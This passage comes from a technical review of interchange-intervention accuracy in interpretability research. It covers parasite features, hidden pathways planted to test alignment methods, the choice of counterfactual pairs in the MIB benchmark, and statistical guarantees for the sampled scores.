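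Nobody would seriously propose that rule, so its high score misleads no one. The second experiment is more concerning because its hypothesis is plausible. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, suggests that a model might add two-digit numbers by computing a carry variable, which is true when the ones digits add up to more than 9. If the base is "The sum of 27 and 64 is", which has a carry, and the source is "The sum of 18 and 11 is", which doesn't, the swap should change the answer from 91 to 81.

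Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but rotations fail to align it with the carry variable. A rotation followed by a 2-by-2 map succeeds, and works best at layer 20. From the score alone, a researcher could conclude that the model has a carry variable and that rotations were too weak to find it.

Sutter and colleagues then swept the two-dimensional space. For each point on a grid, they took a random test prompt, moved its activations to that point, let the model finish, and recorded how the output changed. The original prompts with a carry separate cleanly from those without one along one diagonal of the plot, but they all lie in a region where the output doesn't change. The regions where the answer rises or falls by 10 lie along the other diagonal, so the direction that distinguishes the prompts is perpendicular to the one that changes the answer. The verb-agreement plot has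 the same layout. By contrast, for ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform, singular and plural prompts lie inside the regions for singular and plural output.

Removing the two dimensions from layer 20 of Llama lowered its accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces instead left it at 99.12% on average over ten trials, with a spread of 0.13 points. The model evidently doesn't need these two dimensions to add.

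The small drop is strong evidence against a carry variable there, but it isn't conclusive. Earlier research found that later parts of a language model can compensate for a removed component, so a model might use a variable and still do well without it. It might also hold copies of the variable in other directions. The 0.3-point drop is also more than twice the spread of the random trials, so the model may make some use of the subspace. A large drop wouldn't have validated the feature either. For example, removing the direction for verb number would damage an English model's grammar, but the link from gender to number would still be spurious.

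The parasite reading fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that this model adds two numbers at layer 18. If it also does so on these prompts, it has no obvious use for a separate carry at layer 20. Sutter and colleagues note that the model could still represent the carry non-linearly somewhere.

### Activations that the network never produces by itself

In the toy network, the swap along the diagonal sets $h_2$ to 2, which no input does. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often move activations outside the range that a model naturally produces. They call this divergence harmless if it lies in directions that the later layers ignore, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a route to the output that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Setting $h_1$ to 100 in the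 toy network, for example, is harmless because it changes nothing.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A hidden pathway may be acceptable if the claim is only that a direction can control the output, but it is a problem if the claim is that the model normally computes its answer this way. Grant and colleagues propose an extra training loss that keeps swapped activations close to natural ones, but they tested it only in simple settings, and it reduces harmful and harmless divergence without distinguishing between them. They say they have no principled method for classifying the harmful cases.

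Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the question testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models of up to seven billion parameters. In the simplest version, they add units that respond only when activations go beyond anything the test prompts produce. The units stay at zero on every test prompt, so the models behave as before. Switching the units off after a successful swap shows whether the swap depended on them.

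They then trained DAS for a single direction, which is the same restriction as a rotation. When the task was choosing "he" or "she" to match the subject, swaps in GPT-2 small succeeded 87% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of pathway, and 90% to 95% of those successes depended mostly on the planted pathways. Across all four models the range was 81% to 100%. For subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small mostly used its own mechanism, and the planted share was at most 7%, but that share reached 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

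So a rotation can get a high IIA through the wrong mechanism when a convenient one exists. These figures exclude the pathways that Liu and Chen built to keep every neuron within its usual range, and DAS used those much less. The pathways are artificial, and the experiment doesn't measure how often networks develop them in training.

Measuring how far the swapped activations lie from natural ones failed to identify such cases. On the pronoun task, swaps that succeeded through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough to change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

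### What a careful user can test

The most informative check for a parasite is probably to try the same kind of map on an algorithm that the network can't be following. Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map to make the carry variable change Llama's sums by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Addition doesn't work this way, but the map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. They also used a review's topic, food or entertainment, to control whether Llama called the review positive or negative.

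If a map can attach an absurd effect to a property as easily as the hypothesised one, a high score is weak evidence for the hypothesis. A control task with arbitrary labels wouldn't detect this problem, because a map that attaches an absurd effect still uses a real property of the inputs and generalises to new inputs.

For hidden pathways, Liu and Chen propose a test that looks at the later layers.

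1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record, for each later neuron, the range of its activations in runs that end in each answer.
2. Make the swap and note the answer.
3. Repeat the swap, but hold every later neuron within its recorded range for that answer.
4. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. If most of it goes, the swap relied on unusual activity.

When individual neurons left their usual range, the test ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time, where chance is 50%. It did much worse when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, at 39% to 70% on the three larger models. Extra steps helped in only some of those cases.

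In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions failed this test, which is reassuring. The exception came when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the main directions in which a layer's activations vary and from the direction it would normally choose. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of this restricted search's successes on subject-verb agreement looked suspicious. But the test detects at most 2.6% of planted pathways that keep each neuron in range, so these figures can't rule out pathways of that kind.

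A user can also change the search itself. Liu and Chen added a penalty to DAS for pushing later layers into unnatural states. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. They haven't tried it on larger models.

### Where the authors still disagree

The camps share some researchers. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the 2024 reply and the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, and Christopher Potts co-wrote the reply and later worked with Grant on divergent activations. The camps now agree on the mathematics of these swaps, but not on which swaps misrepresent a network.

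Makelov and colleagues are suspicious of an effect that depends on a part of the direction with no influence on the output. Wu and colleagues answer that faithful representations can have such a part too. Sutter and colleagues instead consider whether the two combined directions are causally unrelated, wherever they lie. They admit that this is hard to define in a deep network and offer two signs of it. One is that the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, such as gender and verb number. The other is that they don't interact in the model's computation. Only the second sign can apply to the carry, because a carry changes the tens digit.

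Liu and Chen ask whether the network's answer after a swap depends on later computation that doesn't occur in ordinary runs with the same answer. Their criterion can accept a swap that the criterion in *Parasite Features* rejects. In the worked example, a swap from "woman" into "man" leaves the activations with a feminine gender and a plural number, just as a sentence about "women" would. The later layers then produce "are" in the ordinary way, so Liu and Chen's criterion accepts the swap. Sutter and colleagues consider it the paradigm case of an unfaithful feature, because gender never determines number in the network.

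Ordinary prompts are enough to settle that example, because the model writes "is" after both subjects. They can't settle the question about the carry, because Llama's sums agree with the algorithm's, so the answer there depends on which criterion a researcher accepts.

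## How the choice of counterfactual inputs changes the score

Two researchers can use the same network, algorithm, layer and alignment map and still report very different scores if they choose different base–source pairs. The Boolean conjunction task from the 81.25% example is small enough to show how this happens.

### Sixteen pairs for "p and q"

Suppose a network answers all four inputs correctly, and we test the causal variable that copies *p*. A swap should make the network combine the source's *p* with the base's *q*. There are 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs to try.

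The swap changes the correct answer only if the source's *p* differs from the base's and the base's *q* is True, which holds for four of the 16 pairs. On the other 12, the network's original answer is still correct, so the do-nothing baseline, an intervention that leaves the network unchanged, scores 12/16, or 75%.

Now take the opposite extreme and copy the whole layer from the source. The network then gives its answer for the source, which depends on the source's *q* as well as its *p*. This is wrong when the source's *p* is True and the two inputs have different values of *q*, which again is the case for four pairs. Copying everything also scores 75%. At least one of the two interventions fails on these seven pairs:

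| Base (*p*, *q*) | Source (*p*, *q*) | Algorithm after the swap | Do nothing | Copy the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, T | T, T | True | False | True |
| F, T | T, F | True | False | False |
| T, T | F, T | False | True | False |
| T, T | F, F | False | True | False |
| T, T | T, F | True | True | False |
| T, F | T, T | False | False | True |
| F, F | T, T | False | False | True |

On the other nine pairs, all three columns would be the same. Only one pair, base (False, True) with source (True, False), makes both interventions fail. The network would output False on either input alone, and only a swap that copies *p* from the source and keeps *q* from the base gives True. A broken network that always outputs False would also score 75% and fail on this pair.

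The network with the two leaks, which scored 81.25% earlier, got 13 of 16 pairs right for each variable, one more than doing nothing would get. It failed the deciding pair for *p* and the corresponding pair for *q*.

Reports of IIA should include the do-nothing baseline alongside the score. The baseline takes almost no compute, because it uses only the network's ordinary answers to the base inputs, with no training or interventions. The input pairs should also include some on which rival hypotheses predict different answers. Adding pairs on which they predict the same answer makes the average more precise but doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses.

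### All pairs, balanced pairs or answer-changing pairs

The definition of IIA averages over every pair, but this doesn't give a neutral baseline. In the three-digit adder, doing nothing scores only 6.7%, because two inputs seldom have the same *x* + *y*. In hierarchical equality, the baseline depends on how often two objects match. If a share *e* of object pairs match, a swap of left equality changes the correct answer with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so doing nothing scores

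$$
1 - 2e(1-e).
$$

With three shapes drawn at random, *e* is 1/3 and the baseline is 55.6%. With ten shapes, the baseline rises to 82% for the same network and algorithm. If the objects are random vectors, as in the DAS experiments, two of them almost never match, so researchers have to create matching pairs on purpose. The baseline is lowest, at 50%, when half of the pairs match.

A researcher can also keep only the pairs whose correct answer changes, which lowers the do-nothing baseline to zero. Makelov and colleagues did this when they swapped activations between prompts with the names in opposite order, so even their 4.2% was above the baseline. But this doesn't guard against copying too much. In the Boolean example, copying the whole layer gets three of the four answer-changing pairs right, again scoring 75%.

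Jing Huang and colleagues made both requirements explicit in 2024 with RAVEL, a benchmark for methods that try to separate the facts a language model stores about something, such as a city's continent, country and language. Suppose the base prompt is about Paris, the source prompt is about Tokyo, and the swap targets the continent. The model should now say Asia if the base prompt asks for the continent, but still say French if it asks for the language. RAVEL averages one score for changing the target attribute and another for leaving the other attributes alone. Swapping nothing scores about 0% on the first and 100% on the second, while copying everything the model knows about the city scores roughly the reverse. Both average about 50%, but the separate scores show which mistake a method makes.

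*MIB*, the interpretability benchmark that suggested the carry variable, includes a part of RAVEL and combines the two requirements into a single IIA score. Half of its base prompts ask for the attribute under test and half ask for another one. Copying the full activation vector gave average scores across layers of 45% to 53% for all three attributes on both models tested, close to the 50% expected from the earlier argument. DAS averaged 75% for continents on both models, 62% and 63% for languages, and 57% and 58% for countries.

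Those figures are less impressive against a baseline of 50% or more. The baseline would also differ between attributes, because two cities often share a continent but seldom a country. If a quarter of the city pairs shared a continent, doing nothing would score 62.5% on that attribute. *MIB* suggests that countries may be harder to separate from the other attributes, but part of the gap could come from the choice of city pairs.

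### How *MIB* fixes its pairs

If research groups draw their own pairs, a new method can look better than an old one because its pairs were easier. *MIB* therefore attaches a fixed set of source inputs to every base input in the training, validation and test data. It also keeps a private test set, and anyone who wants a score on it has to upload their alignment. For the task of choosing between two names, the private set uses names that don't occur in the public one.

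*MIB* argues that the source input largely defines the task. For instance, if the source replaces a name in the sentence with a random one, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is a different ability from producing the right name.

The multiple-choice questions show how much work the sources do. The base question says that salmon meat is pink, asks for its colour, and offers A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. pink. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right option (here the fourth) and then looks up the letter at that position. A swap could carry the position or it could carry the letter. The benchmark uses three types of source to separate them:

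| Source question | Source's answer | Prediction if the swap carries the position | Prediction if the swap carries the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same letters, pink moves to third place | C | C | C |
| New letters (E, Z, F, L), pink stays fourth | L | D | L |
| New letters, pink moves to third place | F | C | F |

The first type can't distinguish swapping a position from swapping a letter. The second can, but a swap that does nothing also gives D, so it is counted as a successful swap of the position. Only the third type rules out every alternative at once, because the expected answer, C, is neither the base's answer nor the source's. The deciding pair in the Boolean example works the same way.

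*MIB* averages over all three types, so an intervention that does nothing scores one third for the position variable. Muratore and Mathis (2026) report a consistent result in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. They swapped a randomly chosen 16-dimensional subspace, which should barely affect a vector with many hundreds of dimensions, and got 33% for the position variable on every model they tried.

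For the letter variable, copying the whole state works on all three types. *MIB* points out that this must score 100% at the last layer, at the word where the model writes its answer, because that state determines the next word.

### A carry that appears and disappears

Two-digit addition is the clearest case in *MIB* of a result that depends on the pairs. The hypothesised variable is the carry, and half of the pairs are random. The benchmark's designers built the other half so that the source has a carry whenever the base has none, and the reverse. (One sentence in the paper describes these pairs as leaving the carry unchanged, but its example and its appendix show that the carry changes.)

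In one example, the base input is 17 + 75 and the source input is 11 + 71. The base has a carry and sums to 92. The source has no carry, so putting its carry value into the base computation changes the algorithm's answer to 82. But 82 is also the source's own answer, so a swap that copies the whole answer, or only its tens digit, passes the test even if the network has no carry variable.

On the constructed pairs alone, the search seemed to locate the carry in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last word of the prompt. *MIB* suggests that it had probably found the tens digit of the answer, which is perfectly correlated with the carry in this set. On the random pairs, where the answer is independent of the carry, the same search failed completely. A researcher who had used only the constructed pairs could easily have concluded that Llama computes the carry.

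The do-nothing baseline should score about 25% on the mixture. Two random sums have different carries about half of the time, so doing nothing is right on about half of the random pairs and none of the constructed ones. Muratore and Mathis measured 26% for a random subspace on both models. An intervention that copies the source's answer gets the constructed pairs right and nearly all of the random pairs wrong, so it would score around 50%.

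DAS averaged 54% on Llama and reached 65% at the best layer, which *MIB* describes as only faint signs of success. The 54% average looks like a partial discovery compared with 25%, but like very little compared with 50%.

### Scores by method and model

*MIB* compares DAS with methods that don't learn new directions from the algorithm. One trains a mask that picks which neurons to swap. Another does the same with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained without labels to re-express activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input. The simplest method copies the full vector. The table gives IIA in per cent, averaged over layers, with the IIA at the best layer in brackets. The last column is for the random subspaces of Muratore and Mathis, which are the same size as the DAS subspaces.

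| Variable and model | DAS | Chosen neurons | Chosen SAE features | Full vector | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, Gemma-2-2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) | 33 (33) |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1-8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) | 33 (33) |
| Answer letter, Gemma-2-2B | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) | 19 (28) |
| Answer letter, Llama-3.1-8B | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) | 16 (31) |
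| Carry, Gemma-2-2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) | 26 (26) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1-8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) | 26 (26) |

The carry scores differ between versions of the benchmark paper. The scores given here come from the latest version, the one Muratore and Mathis could reproduce from the released code.

DAS does best in nearly every case, which *MIB* describes as unsurprising because DAS is the only one of these methods that uses the algorithm's answers to build its features. SAE features did no better than plain neurons, which was less expected, since SAEs had become popular as a way of finding more meaningful units than neurons.

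The best-layer scores for the answer letter are nearly useless for comparing methods, because copying the full vector already reaches 100%. The average over layers is more informative for this variable, but it partly measures how many layers hold the variable. A method could find a variable perfectly in the only three layers that hold it and still get a low average.

The RAVEL results also depend on the type of source, which can be a prompt that asks for a different attribute of another city or a Wikipedia sentence that mentions the city and asks nothing. For the country variable in Gemma, DAS reached high scores in layers 18 and 19 with the prompts and generally lower scores with the Wikipedia sentences. The full vector stayed around or below 50% with the Wikipedia sentences. *MIB* considers these sentences the harder and cleaner test because they have no answer of their own that could match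 the expected one by accident.

### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop turned the benchmark into an open competition, which *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises. Only one team entered the part on causal variables, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a small neural network during training, and the other applies only a squashing function, tanh.

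On the RAVEL questions with Llama, the simpler method raised the average IIA from 75% to 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries and from 63% to 72% for languages. The more flexible method did about as well on those questions, and it added three or four points for the answer position on multiple-choice questions. On the carry, the simpler method scored 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS. The team submitted no carry result for the more flexible method.

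Arad and colleagues point to the vacuity result for non-linear maps and ask for more checks before anyone concludes that the new features are real. Testing every method on the same fixed pairs doesn't settle this, because a flexible method can exploit a weakness in the pairs as well as a rigid one can. However, the added network is used only during training, so some of the gain may come from an easier search rather than a more powerful map.

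### Inputs that the network gets wrong

Most evaluators drop the inputs that the network gets wrong. *MIB* removes every example in which the network fails on the base or any of the sources. Without this filter, a low IIA may only mean that the network is bad at the task.

The filter can remove many pairs. Llama answers 66.5% of the RAVEL questions correctly and Gemma 70.5%. If errors on the base and the source were independent, fewer than half of the pairs made of two questions would remain. The remaining pairs may also differ from the original set. Gemma gets 65% of the two-digit additions right, and if it fails more often on sums with a carry, the filter removes many of the pairs most needed to test the carry hypothesis.

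Most importantly, the filter changes what the score measures, because a network still computes something when it gets a question wrong. Muratore and Mathis studied this using four-option grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset, 79.7% of which Gemma-2-2B answers correctly. They trained one subspace so that swapping it would reproduce the model's own probabilities for the four options, and another so that swapping it would reproduce the correct answer. They then tested both on 589 pairs of new questions, without a filter.

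On the 111 pairs where Gemma gets the source question wrong, the first subspace passed on Gemma's actual answer 85.9% of the time, and the second did so 72.1% of the time. The benchmark's own test keeps only correctly answered questions and checks against the correct answer. On that test, the second subspace scored higher, with 71.45% against 70.03% for the first. Which subspace scored higher therefore depended on which questions were kept and which answers were used for checking. To describe what the network does rather than what it ought to do, it is better to keep all the questions and compare with the network's own answers.

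### Pairs for training and pairs for scoring

The pairs that train a DAS map supply a source for each base and the answer the algorithm gives after the swap. Muratore and Mathis varied these two separately at the answer position in layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, with three runs from different random starts for each condition.

They replaced the algorithm's answer with the model's own probabilities on the source question. If the model gives 82% to the second option of the source question, the target after the swap is 82% on the second option of the base question, whatever letter labels it. They shuffled the sources among the bases to break the pairing. They scored all the conditions with the benchmark's test.

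| Training pairs | Target: model's own probabilities | Target: algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's list | 89.94% | 91.40% |
| Same list, sources shuffled | 89.87% | 90.06% |
| Only the list's 108 base questions, paired at random with each other | 84.24% | |
| All 383 eligible questions, paired at random | 90.84% | |

The pairing itself raised the score by only 0.07 points with one target and 1.34 with the other. One test pair accounts for about 0.8 points, so the larger difference is less than two pairs. The number of different sources mattered more. Training on 108 questions that had to serve as each other's sources lowered the score by 5.63 points compared with the shuffled list, and drawing on all 383 questions recovered those points. With equal data and training time, DAS and the method of Muratore and Mathis performed about the same. Leaving out the filter for correct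 answers in training lowered the score by 0.9 points.

These results come from one variable at one site in one model. Random pairing is easy for this variable because the position from any four-option question can be substituted into any other. The experiment also varied only the training pairs and scored every condition on the same carefully built test pairs, so it gives no reason to think random pairs would be adequate for scoring. The carry result suggests that pairs that are harmless in one of these roles can mislead in the other.

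Another experiment in the same paper shows how much the scoring pairs matter when the map stays fixed. Muratore and Mathis froze the trained subspaces and relabelled the answer options in the test questions.

- With lowercase letters in both base and source, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time.
- With digits in the source and the original letters in the base, they succeeded on 92.4% to 95.8% of pairs.
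- With digits in the base and letters in the source, they succeeded on 45.3% to 49.3% of pairs.

Gemma answers 95.0% of the questions with digit labels correctly, so the last result isn't a failure to understand the question. Muratore and Mathis conclude that the subspace holds the position in a form that doesn't depend on the source's labels, but that the model also uses something else to answer when the labels are digits. If the test set had only used letters, a reader could have concluded from the score that the subspace fully explains how Gemma answers multiple-choice questions.

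The score can also depend on how the evaluator reads the network's output. Gemma writes the carry answers one digit at a time. At layer 19, the benchmark's rule, which lets the model write freely and checks for the expected number, gave 46.3%. A rule that only checks which of two candidate sums the model ranks higher, the one with the carry or the one without, gave 71.3% for the same subspace. The second rule ignores every other number the model might write, and random guessing between the two candidates would score 50%.

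### Guarantees for sampled pairs

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats measuring IIA as a statistical estimation problem. The evaluator first specifies a probability distribution over the inputs the claim covers and another over the interventions. The true score is the average over those distributions, and the IIA measured on a sample of pairs is an estimate of it.

If the evaluator fixes the number of pairs *n* in advance and draws them independently, a standard result by Wassily Hoeffding gives a margin of error that holds for any network. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score lies within

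$$
\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}
$$

of the true one. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. A thousand pairs then give a margin of 4.3 percentage points, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400 pairs. With the 125 or so pairs implied by 0.8 points per pair in the ablation, the margin is 12 points. That is a worst-case figure, and comparisons between methods on the same pairs are more precise, but it puts differences of one or two points in perspective.

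The formula fails if the evaluator looks at the score as it comes in and stops when it looks good. Each look is another chance for a lucky result. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once, with 95% probability for the whole sequence. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% error among all the possible looks, giving the *n*-th look a share of

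$$
\delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2},
$$

and these shares add up to δ. At 1,000 pairs the margin grows from 4.3 to 9.5 points, which is the price of being allowed to look at any time.

A second version gives a much tighter interval when the score is close to 0% or 100%. For each possible value *m* of the true score, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets, pair by pair, that *m* is wrong. If *m* is the true score, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore reject every *m* for which the money reaches 20 units, and the remaining values form the interval. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, this method needed 64 samples to certify that one compressed version of the network had an IIA of at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,141.

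#### Looking for failures on purpose

Evaluators often want to test the pairs that look most likely to fail. This finds counterexamples sooner but biases the plain average. Suppose 1% of the pairs are of a suspicious type, and the evaluator draws 30% of the sample from that type and the other 70% from the original distribution. Suspicious pairs then make up 0.7 × 1% + 30% = 30.7% of the sample. If the network fails on all of them and on nothing else, the raw score is 69.3%, though the true IIA is 99%. Asiaee corrects this bias with weights.

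To correct for the changed sampling, the evaluator weights each pair by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. A suspicious pair gets a weight of 1/30.7, or 0.033, and any other pair gets 1.43. On average, the weighted score equals the score under the original distribution, and the confidence sequence remains valid. No weight can grow very large because the evaluator always draws a fixed share of pairs from the original distribution. The evaluator may use all past results to choose what to test next, but must make that choice before seeing the next outcome.

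Directed sampling can take more samples, not fewer. When Asiaee directed the sampling at units with large outgoing weights, certifying an IIA of at least 90% took 131 samples, compared with 64 for ordinary sampling. The method is more useful for finding failures than for confirming that they are rare. Ordinary sampling still needs many samples to find failures that affect one pair in a thousand.

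#### What the guarantee is relative to

The intervals apply to the distribution the evaluator declared, and in these experiments the choice of distribution changed the score far more than sampling error did. The high-level models were compressed versions of the digit network that each kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. In each test, a random subset of the kept units took their values from another image, in both networks. The table gives the IIA for a 50% and a 10% chance of swapping each kept unit.

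| How the compressed network was made | IIA, 50% chance of swapping each unit | IIA, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the units that vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 |
| Merged units with a learned formula | 0.559 | 0.984 |
| Kept units at random | 0.521 | 0.954 |

With the milder swaps, even a random choice of units scores above 95%. Swapping about 26 of 256 units probably seldom changes either network's output, so the score mostly measures how often the two networks already agree, as the do-nothing baseline does. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several distributions, from weak to strong interventions.

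The guarantee also assumes that the evaluator chose the claim before scoring. A researcher who tries 20 layers and reports the best one has to give each layer a twentieth of the allowed error probability, which widens the fixed margin at 1,000 pairs from 4.3 to 5.8 points.

Asiaee states that the method solves an estimation problem and does not settle whether the score measures the right thing. In the Boolean example, an intervention that does nothing scores 75%, and the method would certify that score to any desired precision, given enough compute.

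## What an intermediate score does and does not show

An evaluator who chooses the pairs carefully, reports the do-nothing baseline and draws a large sample may still get an IIA of 0.78. *MIB* interprets such a score as the degree to which the algorithm faithfully abstracts the network. But in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an analysis is mostly right when 70% of swaps succeed, or whether the algorithm could be "a completely misleading explanation". The score alone can't answer this, because networks that work in quite different ways can have the same average.

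### Three networks that score 0.78

Six inputs, a to f, are enough to show the problem. They form 36 ordered pairs, so an IIA of 0.78 means that 28 swaps succeed. Each row below is one base input, with the sources in order from a to f. A 1 is a success and a 0 is a failure.

| Base input | Partial network | Coarse network | Noisy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 |
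| b | 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 1 0 1 |
| c | 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 0 |
| d | 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 1 1 1 |
| e | 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 |
| f | 0 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 1 1 |
| Successful swaps | 28 of 36 | 28 of 36 | 28 of 36 |
| Largest group in which every swap succeeds | 5 inputs | 4 inputs | 2 inputs |

The partial network follows the algorithm on inputs a to e but not on f. Two of the swaps from other inputs into f succeed by coincidence. A researcher could keep this algorithm and say which inputs it covers.

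The coarse network doesn't follow the algorithm on any input. The part under test holds a simpler quantity that often leads to the same answer as the causal variable. The inputs fall into two groups, a to d and e to f. Swaps within a group always succeed, but swaps between groups fail half the time. In this case, the researcher needs a different algorithm.

In the noisy network, the failures are scattered. Every input is involved in at least one failure, and no three inputs can all exchange activations with one another successfully. Neither a new algorithm nor a restriction to certain inputs would obviously help.

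Even if a network is known to follow the algorithm on only some inputs, an IIA of 0.78 doesn't mean that it does so on 78% of inputs. If swaps succeed only when the network follows the algorithm on both the base and source inputs, an IIA of 0.78 requires it to follow the algorithm on about 88% of inputs, since 0.88² ≈ 0.78. If the other swaps succeed half the time by chance, as they might when the output is True or False, 75% is enough.

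### Searching for the inputs on which swaps succeed

Researchers looked for such groups before IIA was introduced. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied a BERT model on 2,678 examples like those in the DAS paper's BERT experiment, where two sentences differ in one word. They made a swap at one location in the network for every pair of examples (about seven million) and searched for groups within which every swap gave the algorithm's answer. The largest groups they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. The group of 98 used only 13 of the dataset's 69 distinct substituted words, so it wasn't a random sample.

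In the 2021 study of sentences with quantifiers, Geiger and colleagues used this search to measure partial success. They drew 1,000 examples and reported the size of the largest group in which all swaps succeeded. They counted only groups with at least one "impactful" pair, one where the swap changes the algorithm's answer. Pîslar and colleagues consider the measure too rigid, because a single failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same group.

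Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, relax the requirement and add a test on new inputs.

1. Keep only the inputs that the network gets right.
2. Find an alignment, by DAS or by copying a whole activation vector. If the IIA is close to 1, the hypothesis may already be adequate, and if it is at chance, the alignment is probably useless. Scores in between go on to the next step.
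3. Make the swap for every pair of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps succeed.
4. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. The search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and keeps adding whichever input leaves the share of linked pairs highest, until any addition would take it below 98%. The largest group found is a "target bucket". The researcher can remove it and search again, and whatever remains at the end is the "other bucket".
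5. Train a classifier to predict an input's bucket from its features. These can be labels that a person assigns or features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

With a hundred inputs, the 98% threshold allows 99 of the 4,950 pairs to fail, which is enough to admit one input that fails with all the others. The search continues until it has used up this allowance, so a bucket may contain a few inputs that don't belong there.

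### From 0.78 to a missing variable

The clearest demonstration is a logic task for which Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to 99.7% accuracy. The input is six symbols, and the answer depends on three comparisons:

- *o*₁ is True if the third and fifth symbols differ.
- *o*₂ is True if the first and sixth symbols differ.
- *o*₃ is True if the second and fourth symbols are the same.

The answer, *o*₅, is "(*o*₁ and *o*₂) or *o*₃". A network could also compute it as "(*o*₁ or *o*₃) and (*o*₂ or *o*₃)", which gives the same result on every input. Li and colleagues trained the model only on inputs and answers, so they didn't know which formula it would use.

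One experiment started from a deliberately poor hypothesis whose only variable was the answer itself. DAS with a single direction found the answer almost perfectly at the end of the prompt. It also found a site at an earlier position, in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78, compared with about 0.53 without any intervention.

Li and colleagues then linked the inputs at this earlier site. The target bucket contained mostly inputs for which "*o*₁ and *o*₂" is False, and the other bucket mostly inputs for which it is True. IIA was high within each bucket and low between them. The natural explanation is that the direction holds *o*₃ rather than the answer. When "*o*₁ and *o*₂" is False, the answer equals *o*₃, so swaps within that bucket can't show which of the two the direction holds.

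The explanation also accounts for the size of the score. Each comparison is True half of the time, so "*o*₁ and *o*₂" is True for a quarter of inputs, and its value differs between two random inputs 37.5% of the time. If the direction holds exactly *o*₃, a swap fails when that value differs and the source's *o*₃ is False. This happens for 18.75% of pairs, so the predicted IIA is 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. The coarse network in the table is this case with six inputs.

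Li and colleagues then added "*o*₁ and *o*₂" to the hypothesis as a separate variable, *o*₄. DAS located it almost perfectly at a later position and found a weaker signal at an earlier one. When they sorted the inputs again at the weaker site, the target bucket contained only inputs for which *o*₁ is False, which suggested splitting *o*₄ into *o*₁ and *o*₂. Separate searches found *o*₃ at the original 0.78 site and *o*₁ at the weaker *o*₄ site. The model apparently uses the first formula, since the alternative never computes *o*₄.

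Some of the high scores within buckets are uninformative. When *o*₄ is True, the answer is True whatever the other values are, so an intervention that did nothing would score 100% in the other bucket of the first round. It would also score 100% in the target bucket of the second round, where *o*₄ is always False. The buckets were useful because the boundary between them pointed to the missing variable, which the later searches confirmed. To recognise that boundary, the researchers already had to have the comparisons *o*₁ to *o*₃ in mind. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method works within a given task description and candidate alignment and is not an unconstrained search for algorithms.

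### Entity binding and factual recall

Each entity-binding prompt describes ten people in turn, with sentences like "John fills a cup with beer", and then asks who filled a particular container. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct answers over 98% of these prompts correctly. The hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the relevant sentence and then looks up the name there. Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger had previously found that swaps support this hypothesis when the sentence is near the beginning or end of the list, but much less when it is in the middle.

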